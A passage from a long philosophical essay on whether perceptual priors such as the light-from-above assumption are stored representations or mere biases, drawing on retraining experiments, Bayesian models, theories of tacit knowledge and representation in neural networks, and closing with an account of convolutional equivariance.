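That conclusion needs a further step. The hollow in a worn stair also carries information about people who are no longer there and a stable pattern in where they trod, but it does not represent them. Orlandi's requirements restrict what a representation may stand for, but they presuppose that the state stands for something. Repeated exposure to red beside blue might only have strengthened a connection, so that a red disc now slightly activates neurons that would normally respond to a blue disc on its right.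 Such a connection is Orlandi's standard example of a bias.

Mole and Zhao suggest that participants may have seen the red disc as lacking its usual neighbour. If activity in the visual system represented the absent blue disc and then helped determine where the red one appeared, vision would be using a representation to produce a percept, contrary to Orlandi's view. The lasting connection that caused this activity could still be a bias. So the experiment is a bigger problem for the claim that vision uses no representations in producing percepts than for the claim about priors.

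Even that threat depends on the effect being visual. Because there was a three-second delay, the error could have arisen while participants were remembering the position or choosing where to click. Mole and Zhao accept that these processes contribute, but argue that vision probably does too, citing an experiment by Peter Kok and colleagues (2013) in which the pitch of a tone predicted which way a field of dots would drift. The 24 participants' judgements shifted towards the predicted direction, and patterns of activity in early visual areas reflected the direction they judged. This shows that a learned expectation can affect visual cortex, but the task was different, with a cue just before each stimulus, so it doesn't establish that the error with the discs arose in vision. Mole and Zhao call their conclusion provisional.

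### Does the environment make priors idle?

Orlandi's broadest argument is that we don't need priors to explain why we see one thing rather than another. If the visual system assumes that light comes from overhead because it does, then we could explain what we see by the actual direction of the light, without mentioning the assumption.

Many Bayesian explanations have a gap that strengthens this argument. A model of the shaded disc typically starts with only two scenes, a bump and a hollow, although infinitely many would fit the image. A general expectation about light cannot narrow the possibilities to those two. Orlandi thinks the image must do so, because in our world such shading usually comes from a bump or a hollow. If so, the image may also be able to narrow the possibilities to one.

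Researchers who study natural scene statistics, the regularities in images of ordinary environments, have a method that suits this view because it explains what people see using only frequencies in the world. For example, of two identical grey patches, one on a light background looks darker than one on a dark background. To explain this, researchers lay the same pattern over many photographs and record how bright the centre is when the surround has a given brightness. Bright surrounds usually go with bright centres, so a patch on a light background that is no brighter than the one on a dark background is probably a darker surface under stronger light, and people see it as darker.

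Rescorla replies with an example from physics. The net force on a planet explains its acceleration even if nobody has explained the force. If someone later explains the force by the masses of other bodies, the force still explains the acceleration. In the same way, facts about the environment may explain a prior, and the prior may still explain the percept. Orlandi objects that the hypothesis space is a special case, because a model that assumes away most of the uncertainty assumes part of what it is meant to explain. That is a fair complaint about where the two hypotheses come from, but it does not affect the main point, that a cause can still explain its effect when it has a cause of its own.

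The environment also can't explain perception by itself. The frequency of overhead light in the world can affect how someone sees a disc on a laboratory screen only through something that evolution or experience has left in that person. Orlandi agrees that such a thing exists and calls it a bias. The argument from idleness therefore can't show that it is a bias rather than an encoded assumption, because the argument would count equally against biases.

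### Retraining the light-from-above prior

If the preference for overhead light depends on something inside the observer, changing the observer should change what the same disc looks like. *Re-learning the light source prior* (Adams, Graf and Ernst, 2004) describes an experiment that tested this. Observers first looked with one eye at shaded discs turned to various angles and said whether each was a bump or a hollow. Their answers revealed the light direction each observer assumed, which was roughly overhead. They then trained with discs they could both see and touch. The experimenters made each disc feel like the bump or hollow it would be if the light came from 30° to one side of the direction the observer had originally assumed, so some discs that looked like bumps felt like hollows.

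After training, the observers again judged discs by sight alone, and the light direction implied by their answers had shifted slightly towards the trained one. They also judged the lightness of a folded card, whose shading could come from the light or from the surface itself. They had not been trained on this task, but their judgements changed here too.

The abstracts do not give the average shift, but a later experiment indicates the scale of such effects. In *Learning different light prior distributions for different contexts*, observers who trained for a few hours with red and green light learned to treat red light as coming from roughly overhead and green light as shifted by 10°.

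Rescorla takes the results of this kind of training as evidence that priors are real. If observers have a prior about light and training shifts it, we can explain why their judgements change in the direction they do. He gives a second example from Ernst (2007), who exposed people to objects whose brightness and stiffness were correlated, although the two are normally unrelated. Stiffer objects then looked brighter to them.

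According to Rescorla, Orlandi answers that experience has rewired the visual system. Rescorla finds this uninformative because it doesn't explain why a given history of stimuli should lead to one new wiring and not another. The change in lightness judgements supports him. The training concerned only shape, so a new link from shading to shape would not have changed lightness judgements. A shift in an assumed light direction that both judgements use should affect both. Orlandi could say that training rewired a stage that the two tasks share, but the account would then rely on the same feature that made the prior explanatory.

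Other results complicate this. *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior* describes a similar experiment with touch. Afterwards, people's shape judgements reflected a new light direction, but their search for an odd disc among others did not. Kobayashi and colleagues found that people assume a different light direction when judging shape than when judging lightness. So the prior cannot be a single stored direction used in every visual task. Someone who believes in stored priors can posit several of them, or say that search relies on an earlier process. But each addition makes the theory less able to predict which tasks training will affect, and prediction was its advantage over explanations based on rewiring.

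How much observers learn also depends on how feedback is given. In *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010) trained 11 observers by touch alone and another 11 by touch together with stereoscopic depth, which showed the true shape from the start of each trial. The second group learned much less, despite having more information. It showed no reliable change on the first day, whereas the touch-only group changed from the first session. Another ten observers, who received stereoscopic depth only at intervals and without touch, learned about as well as the touch-only group.

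Adams and colleagues conclude that correcting a mistake drives the learning. Observers who first saw a bump and then felt a hollow had to revise what they saw, whereas observers who had stereoscopic depth throughout never made the mistake. This resembles how an artificial network learns by reducing its errors, the comparison Orlandi favours. The result does not refute Rescorla, whose main claim is about what changes, not how. But he also expected the best theory of how priors change to itself involve Bayesian inference, and the simplest version of that idea does not fit an effect in which more reliable information produces less learning.

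Both groups that trained by touch still showed effects during the following week, although they had returned to ordinary surroundings, where most light comes from above. Adams and colleagues suggest that the observers kept a separate assumption for the laboratory. In the experiment with red and green light, people also learned different light directions for different contexts. Observers therefore store more than one light direction, and the situation determines which one applies.

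The philosopher Ned Block raises a more general doubt. If a system can behave as if it had a prior, it can also behave as if that prior had changed. Rescorla accepts that this is possible but asks for a worked-out model that explains the changes as well as Bayesian models do. Reinforcement learning, in which rewards gradually adjust a system's responses, is one candidate, but Rescorla points out that it needs feedback and that people sometimes adjust without any. In one study, people estimated distances they had travelled in virtual reality. Their estimates drifted towards the experiment's average distance, even though they received no feedback after a few practice trials. This reply works well for that study but less well for the light prior, where touch gave observers feedback on trial after trial that they had been wrong.

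Evidence about innateness does not settle whether a perceptual prior is a bias or an encoded assumption, since an innate preference need not be represented. *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate* lists Hershberger's work among the sources others cite for an innate assumption that light comes from above. Hershberger reared chicks under light from below. If these chicks still respond to shading as though light came from above, they cannot have learned to do so from exposure to overhead light. An innate preference would still be compatible with retraining in adults.

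### Separating a prior from a response

The retraining experiments infer a prior from people's answers. In the 2010 study, Adams and colleagues chose the mean and concentration of the light distribution that best reproduced each observer's judgements, ignoring noise in the observer's measurement of the shading. This simplification is reasonable for bold, clear discs, but in general a response depends on both the prior and the noise, and many combinations of the two produce the same response.

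Suppose someone has to judge the direction of a lamp from an imperfect cue, with 0° meaning straight overhead. The prior is a bell curve with mean m and spread s, and the errors in the cue also follow a bell curve, with spread n. For a reading r, Bayes's rule gives the estimate

estimate = m + (r − m) × s² / (s² + n²).

With a prior mean of 0°, a prior spread of 20° and noise of 10°, the fraction is 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8. A reading of 30° therefore yields an estimate of 24°, because the prior shifts it towards overhead. Doubling both the prior spread and the noise gives 1600 / (1600 + 400), which is also 0.8, so the estimate is still 24°.

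The two observers would also agree for every other reading, so an experimenter could not tell from a graph of estimates against readings which prior either of them had. But with the lamp in a fixed position, the first observer's estimates would have a spread of 8° and the second's a spread of 16°. To identify the prior, the experimenter must therefore measure the noise as well.

A system that always multiplies the reading by 0.8 would also output 24°, but it would contain no prior that anyone could separate from the rest of its processing. Changing only the noise would distinguish it from a system with a separable prior. If the noise doubles to 20° and the prior spread stays at 20°, the fraction falls to 400 / (400 + 400) = 0.5. A system that combines its prior with the current noise level then outputs 15°, while the system with the fixed multiplier still outputs 24°.

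This is the reasoning behind what Laurence Maloney and Pascal Mamassian (2009) call Bayesian transfer. Orlandi quotes their definition of a Bayesian observer as one with "access to separate representations of gain, likelihood, and prior". Gain means the rewards and penalties for the possible responses, and the likelihood includes the noise. If these representations are separate, an observer who has learned a prior under one level of noise should immediately apply it correctly under another. A gradual adjustment might mean that the observer had learned a new mapping.

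Rescorla cites an experiment by Ulrik Beierholm, Steven Quartz and Ladan Shams (2009) on how people combine information from different senses, in which the likelihood changed while the prior stayed fixed. In the lamp example, this is like doubling the noise and finding that a prior spread of 20° still explains the new answers. The result is good evidence against a single fixed mapping. The paper's title goes further and describes priors as encoded independently from likelihoods. But if two quantities are independent in a model of people's behaviour, that does not by itself show that the brain encodes either of them.

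Brain recordings provide some evidence about the noise. Gross discusses a 2015 study by van Bergen and colleagues, who scanned people judging the tilt of striped patches and used activity in early visual areas to estimate how uncertain the visual system was on each trial. When the estimated uncertainty was high, judgements varied more and showed a stronger bias. Variation in the patches could not explain the link between uncertainty and the variability of judgements. This suggests that a state in visual cortex carries information about the noise, which a system needs to adjust the weight of a prior. The study provides much less evidence about where the prior is. Block objects that a state can be sensitive to uncertainty without representing it. The roots of pea plants respond to how variable the nutrients are in different patches of soil, but few people would say that the plants represent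 variability.

A system could also pass the transfer test without a separate prior, for example by using a look-up table with a row for each reading and a column for each noise level. For a reading of 30°, the table might hold 24° in one column and 15° in the next. Rescorla accepts that such a table could mimic Bayesian inference, though he sees no model of this kind that explains human perception as well as Bayesian models do.

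A harder test would combine transfer with retraining. Suppose training under low noise moves the prior mean from 0° to 10°. For a reading of 30°, the low-noise output becomes 10 + (20 × 0.8) = 26°. A system with one separate prior should then output 10 + (20 × 0.5) = 20° under high noise, without any high-noise training. The table would still output 15°, because training has changed only its low-noise column.

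Even this harder test would not establish that the separate prior is a representation, because a pointer on a dial with two springs attached could pass it. One spring pulls the pointer towards 0° and the other towards the reading, each with a force proportional to the distance. If the second spring is four times as stiff as the first, the pointer comes to rest at 24° for a reading of 30°. If noise in the cue weakens the second spring until the two are equally stiff, the pointer rests at 15°. Moving the first spring's anchor to 10° changes these positions to 26° and 20°, as the test requires.

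The first spring is a separate part that functions as a prior, and a mechanic could adjust it without touching anything else. Orlandi could still call it a bias, since it only pulls the pointer one way. Rescorla could say that the position of its anchor implicitly encodes the prior mean. The transfer test cannot distinguish these descriptions, because both predict every position of the pointer. To side with Rescorla, one would need a reason to call an anchor at 10° inaccurate, and not just badly placed, when lamps are on average overhead.

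## What would make a constraint a stored content

The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program say of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark helped predict the rival's play, since an opponent could usually count on chasing its queen around the board. Yet nothing in the rival program meant "I should get my queen out early". The habit emerged from how the whole program worked.

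The program and the pointer that a spring pulls towards overhead both behave as if they held an assumption, but an engineer could explain either of them without mentioning one. Philosophers have proposed several ways to tell whether such a system contains the assumption as a content or merely acts in accordance with it.

### Information that no symbol carries

Discussing Dennett's chess story, Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, points out that the running system matters, not the text of the program. Suppose that, in certain circumstances, a rule makes the system adopt the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. If those circumstances usually arise early in the game, the running system will represent the goal of deploying its queen, although no line of the program mentions queens. Similarly, a preference could appear in a vision network's activations even if none of its weights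 spells it out.

The harder case is a program that never forms such a goal. The information that the queen should come out early may then lie in the order of the program's steps. Cummins describes a program for finding faults in circuits that checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. Its reaching the capacitors therefore carries the information that the power supply works, though no symbol in memory records this. A chess program might similarly consider its lowest-rated pieces first and turn to the queen only when no other move scores well enough. If its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are rare in an opening, it will turn to the queen too early.

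The information may also lie partly in the surroundings. Directions that consist of left turns, right turns and a parked car lead to a particular house, but nobody could work out where the house is without following them on the ground or on a detailed map. A chess program's tactics might likewise bring out the queen only because good opponents respond in ways that force it out. Similarly, a network that reports a bump whenever a disc is white at the top gets shapes right in a world lit from overhead, although its rule includes nothing about light.

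Finally, the program might contain an instruction to deploy the queen if it is early in the game. Cummins denies that even this instruction would make the system represent the rule. A rubber band stretches when someone pulls it, but it does not represent a rule that it should stretch. The chess system does represent the positions of the pieces, because other instructions make it record the board for later use.

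According to Cummins, the instruction stored on the computer's disk is a representation for the interpreter, the separate software that runs the chess program, and not for the chess system itself. This distinction matters for neural networks, whose weights are usually stored in a file as numbers. The software that runs the network reads those numbers and uses them in its multiplications, but it does not follow that the network has access to them. In a simulation of Marr and Poggio's network, the simulator reads the number ε, while the network just has connections of that strength, so ε is a weaker parallel to the car computer's figure for the slope than it first seemed.

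Cummins thinks unrepresented information matters. A system's knowledge can affect its behaviour only because the system executes rules, and it need not know those rules. He reserves "knowledge" and "belief" for representations that a system can use as premises and revise in light of evidence. But he allows that inexplicit information can be false, since someone who follows the directions and arrives at a bus depot can fairly complain that the directions were wrong.

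### One state behind many effects

In the 1980s, the philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies worked out a test for whether a system contains an unstated rule. Their example is a language with a hundred sentences, each made of one of ten names and one of ten predicates. If "a" names John and "F" means bald, then "Fa" means that John is bald. One person might memorise the meanings of all hundred sentences separately, while another might learn the ten names and ten predicates and combine them. Both would interpret every sentence correctly, so we couldn't tell from their answers which method they used.

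Damage would distinguish the person who learned the words from the person who memorised the sentences. The person who learned the words has one state connected with "a", which helps to produce the interpretation of all ten sentences about John. Losing that state would disrupt those ten and leave the other ninety intact. The person who memorised the sentences has no such state, and would normally lose them one at a time. Learning would also distinguish the two. Someone who discovers that "a" names Jim rather than John can correct all ten interpretations at once only if they share a state.

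Davies requires in general that the causal structure inside the system mirror the logical structure of the theory we attribute to it. Where the theory derives many consequences from one rule, the system must have one state that is a common cause of the corresponding behaviour. Evans did not consider such a state a belief, because a belief can serve many projects and this state serves only to interpret sentences. Tacit knowledge in this sense can therefore be isolated, so the isolation that Pylyshyn found in visual constraints does not prevent them from being tacit knowledge.

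In the retraining experiments, lightness judgements shifted along with shape judgements, but visual search did not. By this test, those results suggest that a single state serves both kinds of judgement but not visual search. Marr and Poggio's network would fail the test for the uniqueness constraint if it were built from separate parts, because each inhibitory connection covers only one pair of rivals. A simulation in which these connections all take their strength from a single parameter, ε, would pass. The two would give identical outputs, but Evans and Davies meant their test to detect differences that outputs do not show.

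However, a part can easily be a common cause without representing anything. The mainspring of a clock drives the hands and the chime, and stopping it disrupts both, but it does not represent the time. The spring that pulled the pointer towards overhead would also pass the test, since it affects every reading. The test shows whether a separate part corresponds to a rule, but we still need a reason to think that this part has the rule as its content.

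Another approach treats explicitness as a matter of degree, measured by how much work a process must do to get the information. A process can read a stored value for the light's direction immediately. A network that merely connects white-topped discs with bumps also contains some information about light, but another process could extract it only by feeding in a test disc and observing the output. This measure explains why stored parameters seem more like representations than wiring does. But an encrypted list of lighting directions would still be a list of lighting directions, even though it would be hard to use, so ease of access cannot be all that gives a state its content.

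### Bias without representation

In 2017, the philosopher William Ramsey complained that theorists of neural networks count almost any causal step between input and output as a representation. He called this outlook "utterly vacuous" (quoted in Yetman 2025, *Representation in large language models*). The complaint applies equally to tacit representation. Every disposition has some physical basis, and if that basis always represented the rule that describes the disposition, a wine glass would represent the fact that it breaks when dropped.

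Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, offers a way to keep talking about biases without this consequence. She defines a bias by its function, as whatever leads a system from evidence that fits several conclusions to one of them. Her main visual example is the preference for overhead light. Many mechanisms can play the role of a bias. She imagines three evaluators who reject a woman's application to study mathematics. The first has written books arguing that women are worse at abstract thought. The second sincerely professes egalitarian principles but has an unconscious association. The third is a program that compares applicants with past successes, most of whom were men. All three are biased in the same direction, but only the first needs an explicit belief that women are worse at abstract thought.

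*The (Dis)unity of psychological (social) bias* (2024) describes how a bias could operate without being represented anywhere. People tend to assume that tigers share a hidden nature that explains their stripes and their temper. A mechanism built into the mind may make people reason this way whenever they represent something as a tiger, without their needing to represent any hidden nature. Similarly, a visual system could move from representing shading to representing a bump without representing where the light usually is.

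The argument shows that bias does not require representation, but some biases may still be representations. Johnson also thinks that whether a bias is a representation matters in practice. A bias that rests on a theory about a group may respond to argument, whereas one that rests on perceptual statistics may need training with counterexamples. How a bias responds to attempts to change it is therefore evidence about how the system realises it.

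### Where content might come from

The philosopher Nicholas Shea holds that representation requires two things beyond causal influence, both of which the wine glass lacks. On his account, representations are internal states that stand in exploitable relations to the world, such as correlation or correspondence, and they interact in processes that serve some task or function. Natural selection and learning help explain why such arrangements exist, because they preserve systems that perform their tasks well.

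Function is meant to explain how a state can misrepresent something, which correlation cannot do. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, and also when someone sees a horse in poor light. The state correlates better with "a dog, or a horse in poor light" than with "a dog", so if correlation fixed its content, it would mean the former and the horse would not be a mistake. But if the state exists because it guided behaviour that succeeded when a dog was present, there is a reason to say that it means "dog" and that the horse produces an error.

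This gives Rescorla some of what he needs in the spring case. If a process of trial and error had kept the spring's anchor at positions that matched the average lamp, an anchor at 10° in a world where lamps average 0° would be failing at its function. But a heart that beats too slowly also fails at its function without misrepresenting anything. The anchor must also correspond to a lighting direction, and the rest of the device must exploit that correspondence. Orlandi would dispute that a pull on a pointer amounts to exploiting it.

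Under the theory, a state's origin also affects whether it has content. Landau and Keren discuss Swampman, an imaginary duplicate of a person that lightning creates by accident. Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first and would acquire it as he learned from feedback. A network with random weights that happened to favour overhead light would be in a similar position. But Landau and Keren note that functions can come from design as well as from learning, so an engineer's deliberate choice of wiring is not ruled out as content just because no training produced it.

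### Criteria for neural networks

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) turns ideas shared by many of these theories into criteria researchers can apply to a network. Her examples come from language models. If a model labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, someone might suggest that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation assumes that the model has a state representing the word's part of speech, and that this state is wrong here.

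Her criteria apply to a pattern of activations, meaning the activations that one part of the network produces across all the inputs in a task. The pattern represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the network uses that information to perform the task, and if particular activations can misrepresent the property. She treats a successful probe as evidence that the pattern carries the information. Testing for use requires removing the information while leaving the rest of the activations unchanged. If the network uses the information, its performance should then get worse.

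For Harding, an activation misrepresents a property if it leads later processing to treat the input as having that property when it doesn't. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) restates this as an experiment. Researchers copy information from the activations for one input into those for another, and check whether this makes the network more likely to wrongly treat the second input as having the property. With shaded discs, they could copy the state produced by a scene lit from below into the processing of a disc that is white at the top, and check whether the network classifies the disc as a hollow.

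Yetman accepts most of this but drops the requirement of possible error. Four conditions are meant to be jointly sufficient for representation, though perhaps not necessary: a state carries information about something, the system can exploit this information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to that thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind the behaviour. These conditions exclude some of the cases Ramsey complained about. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the printer's, but it does not represent the ink, because nobody who navigates with it does anything that depends on the ink.

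The case against requiring error also uses the map. For a driver who stays on the highways, a map that shows Toronto's highways correctly and everything else wrongly works as well as a perfect map. A driver who uses an accurate map upside down will reliably fail. Yetman concludes that accuracy and inaccuracy do not by themselves explain success and failure. That is right, but Harding requires only that a state can be inaccurate, not that its inaccuracy causes failure. The highway map meets that requirement because it is wrong about the side streets.

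Harding looks for vehicles among patterns of activations, but an active circuit could also be a vehicle. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers a network that must judge whether pairs of inputs, such as two faces, are the same in some respect. It argues that the vehicle for "same" need not be a set of points in the space of possible activations. A circuit can represent two inputs as the same while it processes them, and can misrepresent them when they differ. This view allows more kinds of vehicle, but the content still concerns the inputs being processed, not a general fact about the world.

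*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) classes both weights and activations as "statistical encodings", which compress regularities in data. On this view, they contain more than tree rings, which only correlate with a tree's age. But a state becomes a full representation only when the system handles it in a way that is sensitive to its content. A learned regularity in the weights would therefore not count as a full representation just because someone could recover the statistics of the training images from it.

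### Five tests

These discussions suggest five tests for whether a system represents a regularity such as the usual direction of light. The system should have an identifiable vehicle, the vehicle should carry information about the regularity, and later processing should use that information. The vehicle should also be capable of error, and it should be possible to alter it selectively and so change the behaviour that depends on it. None of the tests is universally accepted.

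On Cummins's reading, Dennett would reject the demand for a vehicle, because he allows us to attribute an assumption to a system whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well. Most of the others accept the demand but disagree about what can meet it. Evans and Davies require a single state, but whether a network has one may depend on how researchers divide it up. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that the number of units of meaning one popular method finds depends on the experimenter's settings, and they doubt that any division is uniquely correct. If they are right, a common cause at one level of description may be many causes at another.

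Information is harder to test for a general fact than for a fact about one image. The mutual information between a state X and a feature Y is

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the feature and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the state. If light comes from above in four images out of five, the uncertainty about its direction is 0.72 bits. A state that always matches the light in the image removes all of this and carries 0.72 bits. A parameter that always stands at "above" removes none, because it has the same value whatever the image. Harding makes the general point that a constant carries only trivial information.

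That result does not show that the parameter has no content. The usual direction of light is the same for every image, so nothing could correlate with it across images. It varies only between environments. Suppose half of a large set of networks were trained where light usually comes from above, and half where it usually comes from below. If the parameter always ended up matching the training environment, we could infer a network's environment from it, and it would carry one bit. The experiment should therefore vary the training images as well as the test images, as Han and colleagues did when they compared two copies of their network. But this test is easier to pass, because wiring would also carry a bit if engineers chose it to suit the local light.

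Use is the test that the fewest philosophers reject, but they disagree about how strict it should be. Cummins requires a representation to be available to the system and, for belief, to serve as a premise. Evans and Davies require only a causal role in the right range of cases. Engineers often call every intermediate activation a representation, whether or not the system uses it.

Harding requires that a representation can be in error, and Yetman does not. Cummins would deny that the possibility of error distinguishes representation from anything else, since in his example, directions to a house can be wrong without containing a symbol for its location.

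Selective alteration is central for Evans and Davies. Yetman treats it as evidence that a system can exploit some information rather than as part of what representation is. Orlandi could accept that a part passes the test and still call it a bias, as with the spring. The test is also hard to carry out, because one set of activations may carry information about several properties. Harding warns that removing a language model's encoding of whether a noun is singular could disturb its encoding of sentence structure. Similarly, changing a vision network's state for light direction could change its state for contrast.

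### Three networks with the same preference

Three hypothetical networks each perform two tasks. They classify a shaded disc as a bump or a hollow, and a dark patch below an object as its shadow or a stain. All three classify a disc with its white end up as a bump and the patch as a shadow, which is correct if light comes from above.

The wired network has one connection from "brighter at the top" to "bump" and a separate one from "dark patch below" to "shadow". Training cannot change either connection. No quantity in the network corresponds to a direction of light.

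The parameter network has a number d, which is +1 for light from above and −1 for light from below. To classify a disc, the network subtracts the brightness of the bottom half from that of the top half, multiplies the result by d, and classifies the disc as a bump if the product is positive. It also uses d in the shadow task. Training has set d to +1, and this value is the same for every image.

The estimating network works out the light for each image. It computes

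e = 2 + evidence,

where e is the logarithm, in base 2, of the odds that the light is above. The constant 2 corresponds to odds of four to one before the network considers any evidence from the image. A plain disc gives no evidence about the light, so e is 2 and the network reports a bump. If a highlight on a nearby object favours light from below by eight to one, the evidence is −3 and e is −1. The odds are now two to one in favour of light from below, and the network reports a hollow. Both tasks use e.

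| Test | Wired network | Parameter network | Estimating network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable vehicle | Only the connection for each task | d | e for this image, and perhaps the constant 2 for light in general |
| Information | None across images, some across designs if engineers fit them to the light | None across images, some across training environments | e varies with the light in the image, and the constant resembles d |
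| Use | Each connection serves one task | Both tasks use d | Both tasks use e, and the constant acts only through e |
| Possible error | The answer can be wrong, but no further state is wrong about light | Yes, if d has the function of matching the light | Clearly for e, and for the constant if it has the function of matching the usual odds |
| Selective alteration | Reversing one connection changes one task | Reversing d changes both tasks | Resetting e changes both tasks for one image, and changing the constant alters the default |

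There is wide agreement that e is a representation. It varies with the light, both tasks depend on it, and it causes errors when the evidence is misleading. It can also meet Orlandi's requirement that a representation stand for something absent, since the lamp need not be in the picture. But e represents the light in one image, which leaves open whether anything represents light in general.

There is nearly as much agreement that the wired network does not represent that light comes from above. It fails the test of Evans and Davies because its performance on the two tasks has no common cause. Cummins would say that it executes two rules, and Johnson could call it biased without looking for a representation. Dennett could still say that it thinks light comes from above, because that description predicts its answers. It is less clear whether the network meets Yetman's conditions, since its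 connections carry some information across designs and play a causal role in robust behaviour that depends on light. If that is enough to meet them, some of what Ramsey wanted to exclude counts as representation.

The agreement depends on how the engineer arranged the wiring, though, not on the wiring being fixed. Suppose a single soldered wire determined whether the sign was reversed for both tasks, so that turning the wire round changed both. It would then do what d does, so Evans and Davies would have to treat the two alike. Training can reset d and only an engineer can reset the wire, but that difference does not settle whether either represents anything.

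The theories disagree about whether d is a stored content. It passes Evans and Davies's test. For Cummins, the answer would depend on whether d is data that the two tasks consult or part of the program that they execute, and in a neural network this is often unclear. A weight is part of how the network processes its input, but a unit that is always on and feeds both tasks looks more like a stored value. Orlandi would say that d skews both tasks but represents nothing.

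Anyone who grants that d has a content must also say what it is. It might be that light usually comes from above, or that light comes from above in the present image. If one image in five is lit from below, the general claim is always true, but the particular claim is false a fifth of the time. Training sets d from many images, which favours the general content, but the tasks use d as though every image were lit from above, which favours the particular one. Reversing d cannot decide between them, because both predict the same change in the answers.

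The constant in the estimating network is a better candidate for general content, because it can be wrong by degrees. If light came from above nine times in ten, the right constant would be about 3.2. With a constant of 2, evidence of light from below would override the default too easily. No claim about a single image would explain why 3.2 is correct. The constant is also a common cause of the default in both tasks. But neither task accesses it directly, and the network cannot revise it while running. It therefore does not meet Cummins's conditions for belief, and Orlandi could again call it a bias.

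A small addition would remove most of these doubts. Suppose the network kept a count of how often strong evidence had shown the light to be above or below, and calculated the constant from that count. After eighteen scenes lit from above and two lit from below, it would set the constant to 3.2. New evidence could correct this record of past lighting, and other processes could use it, for example to decide where to look for a lamp. On a disc with no other cues, this network would still give the same answer as the wired one.

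## What convolution and self-attention fix in advance

It was easy to see what the engineer had fixed in the three hypothetical networks, but it is harder in a real convolutional network, because the fixed part is mostly missing connections and weights that must be equal. We can see these restrictions by starting with a layer that has neither and adding them one at a time.

### From a million weights to nine

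Suppose a layer turns a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels into a 32 by 32 grid of numbers. In a dense layer, a separate weight connects each of the 1,024 pixels to each of the 1,024 outputs, which makes 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights. Each output can be any weighted sum of the pixels. One output might add the top left pixel to the bottom right pixel, while the output next to it has a weight of zero for both.

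If each output instead depends only on the 3×3 window of pixels around its own position, it keeps nine weights, and the layer has 1,024 × 9 = 9,216. (Only 8,836 of these connect to real pixels, because windows at the edge extend beyond the image.) This restriction, called locality, removes more than 99% of the weights. Each window still has its own nine weights, so the layer could detect bright edges at one position and dark spots at the next.

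The last step is to make every window use the same nine weights. The layer then has only nine weights and is a convolutional layer with a single filter. Sharing the weights makes the layer equivariant to translation, which means shifting the image shifts the output by the same amount.

A layer can also share weights without being local. Each output then depends on the whole image, but the weight on each pixel depends only on its distance and direction from the output. If the image wraps around, so that the right edge borders the left and the bottom borders the top, the layer needs 1,024 weights.

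| Each output depends on | Separate weights for each output | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |
| A 3×3 window | 9,216 | 9 |

Local filters sometimes work better when they are not shared across positions. *Convolutional Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, gives the example of photographs cropped to a centred face. A network needs to detect eyebrows near the top of these images and a chin near the bottom, so there is little reason to use the same filters in both places.

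### Why the output moves with the image

The proof of equivariance takes a few lines. Let I(x) be the brightness of the image at position x, where x stands for both coordinates. Let w(i) be the filter's weight for the pixel at offset i from the centre of the window. The output at x is the sum over all offsets

S(x) = Σ w(i) I(x + i).

Shifting the image by t gives a new image I′(x) = I(x − t). The output for the new image is

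S′(x) = Σ w(i) I′(x + i) = Σ w(i) I((x − t) + i) = S(x − t),

which is the old output shifted by t.

The last step works only because w(i) is the same at every x. If each position had its own weights w(x, i), the output for the shifted image would use the weights at x, while the shifted output would use those at x − t. The two outputs would agree for every image only if these weights were equal, so equivariance to all shifts requires shared weights. The proof holds for a window of any size, so it doesn't depend on locality.

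Replacing negative sums with zero preserves equivariance, because the network applies the same operation at every position. Stacking equivariant layers also preserves it. But convolution is not in general equivariant to rotation or changes of scale. The filter that gave 60 on the upright disc gave −60 on the inverted one, so inverting the disc changed the response's value instead of only moving it.

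### Borders, strides and pooling

The proof assumes that there is always a pixel at x + i, which is false at the edge of an image. Engineers usually fill the gap with zeros, which is called zero padding. Suppose a filter adds each pixel to its two neighbours. With zeros beyond the ends, a row of five pixels that all have brightness 1 gives the output 2, 3, 3, 3, 2. The output is lower at the ends even though the row is uniform, and a trained network can use such differences to tell where in the image something is. With 3×3 filters, the effect can spread inwards by one pixel per layer, so in an image 32 pixels wide it can reach every unit by the sixteenth layer.

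*Generalization capabilities of translationally equivariant neural networks* (2021) describes circular padding, which joins opposite edges and makes the equivariance exact. This suits data on a grid that wraps round, but in a landscape photograph it would put the sky next to the ground.

Stride is a second source of error. To save computation, many layers move the filter two pixels at a time instead of one, which is equivalent to computing every output and keeping only every second one in each direction. Pooling layers often do the same. Max pooling, for example, keeps only the largest value in each small group.

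*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) gives the example of the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max pooling over successive pairs produces 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row moves one step to the left and its first value wraps round to the end, the pairs become (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the output is 1, 1, 1, 1. No shift turns one output into the other. Taking the maximum at every position preserves equivariance, but discarding half the results breaks it.

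A layer with a stride of s is exactly equivariant only to shifts by multiples of s. Strides multiply, so a network with five stride-2 layers is exactly equivariant only to shifts by multiples of 32 pixels horizontally and vertically, which make up one in 1,024 of all whole-pixel shifts.

Engineers can reduce or remove the error. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) attributes it to a violation of the sampling theorem, which sets how closely spaced samples must be to capture fine detail. Blurring the values before discarding some of them removes much of that detail and brings the layer closer to equivariance.

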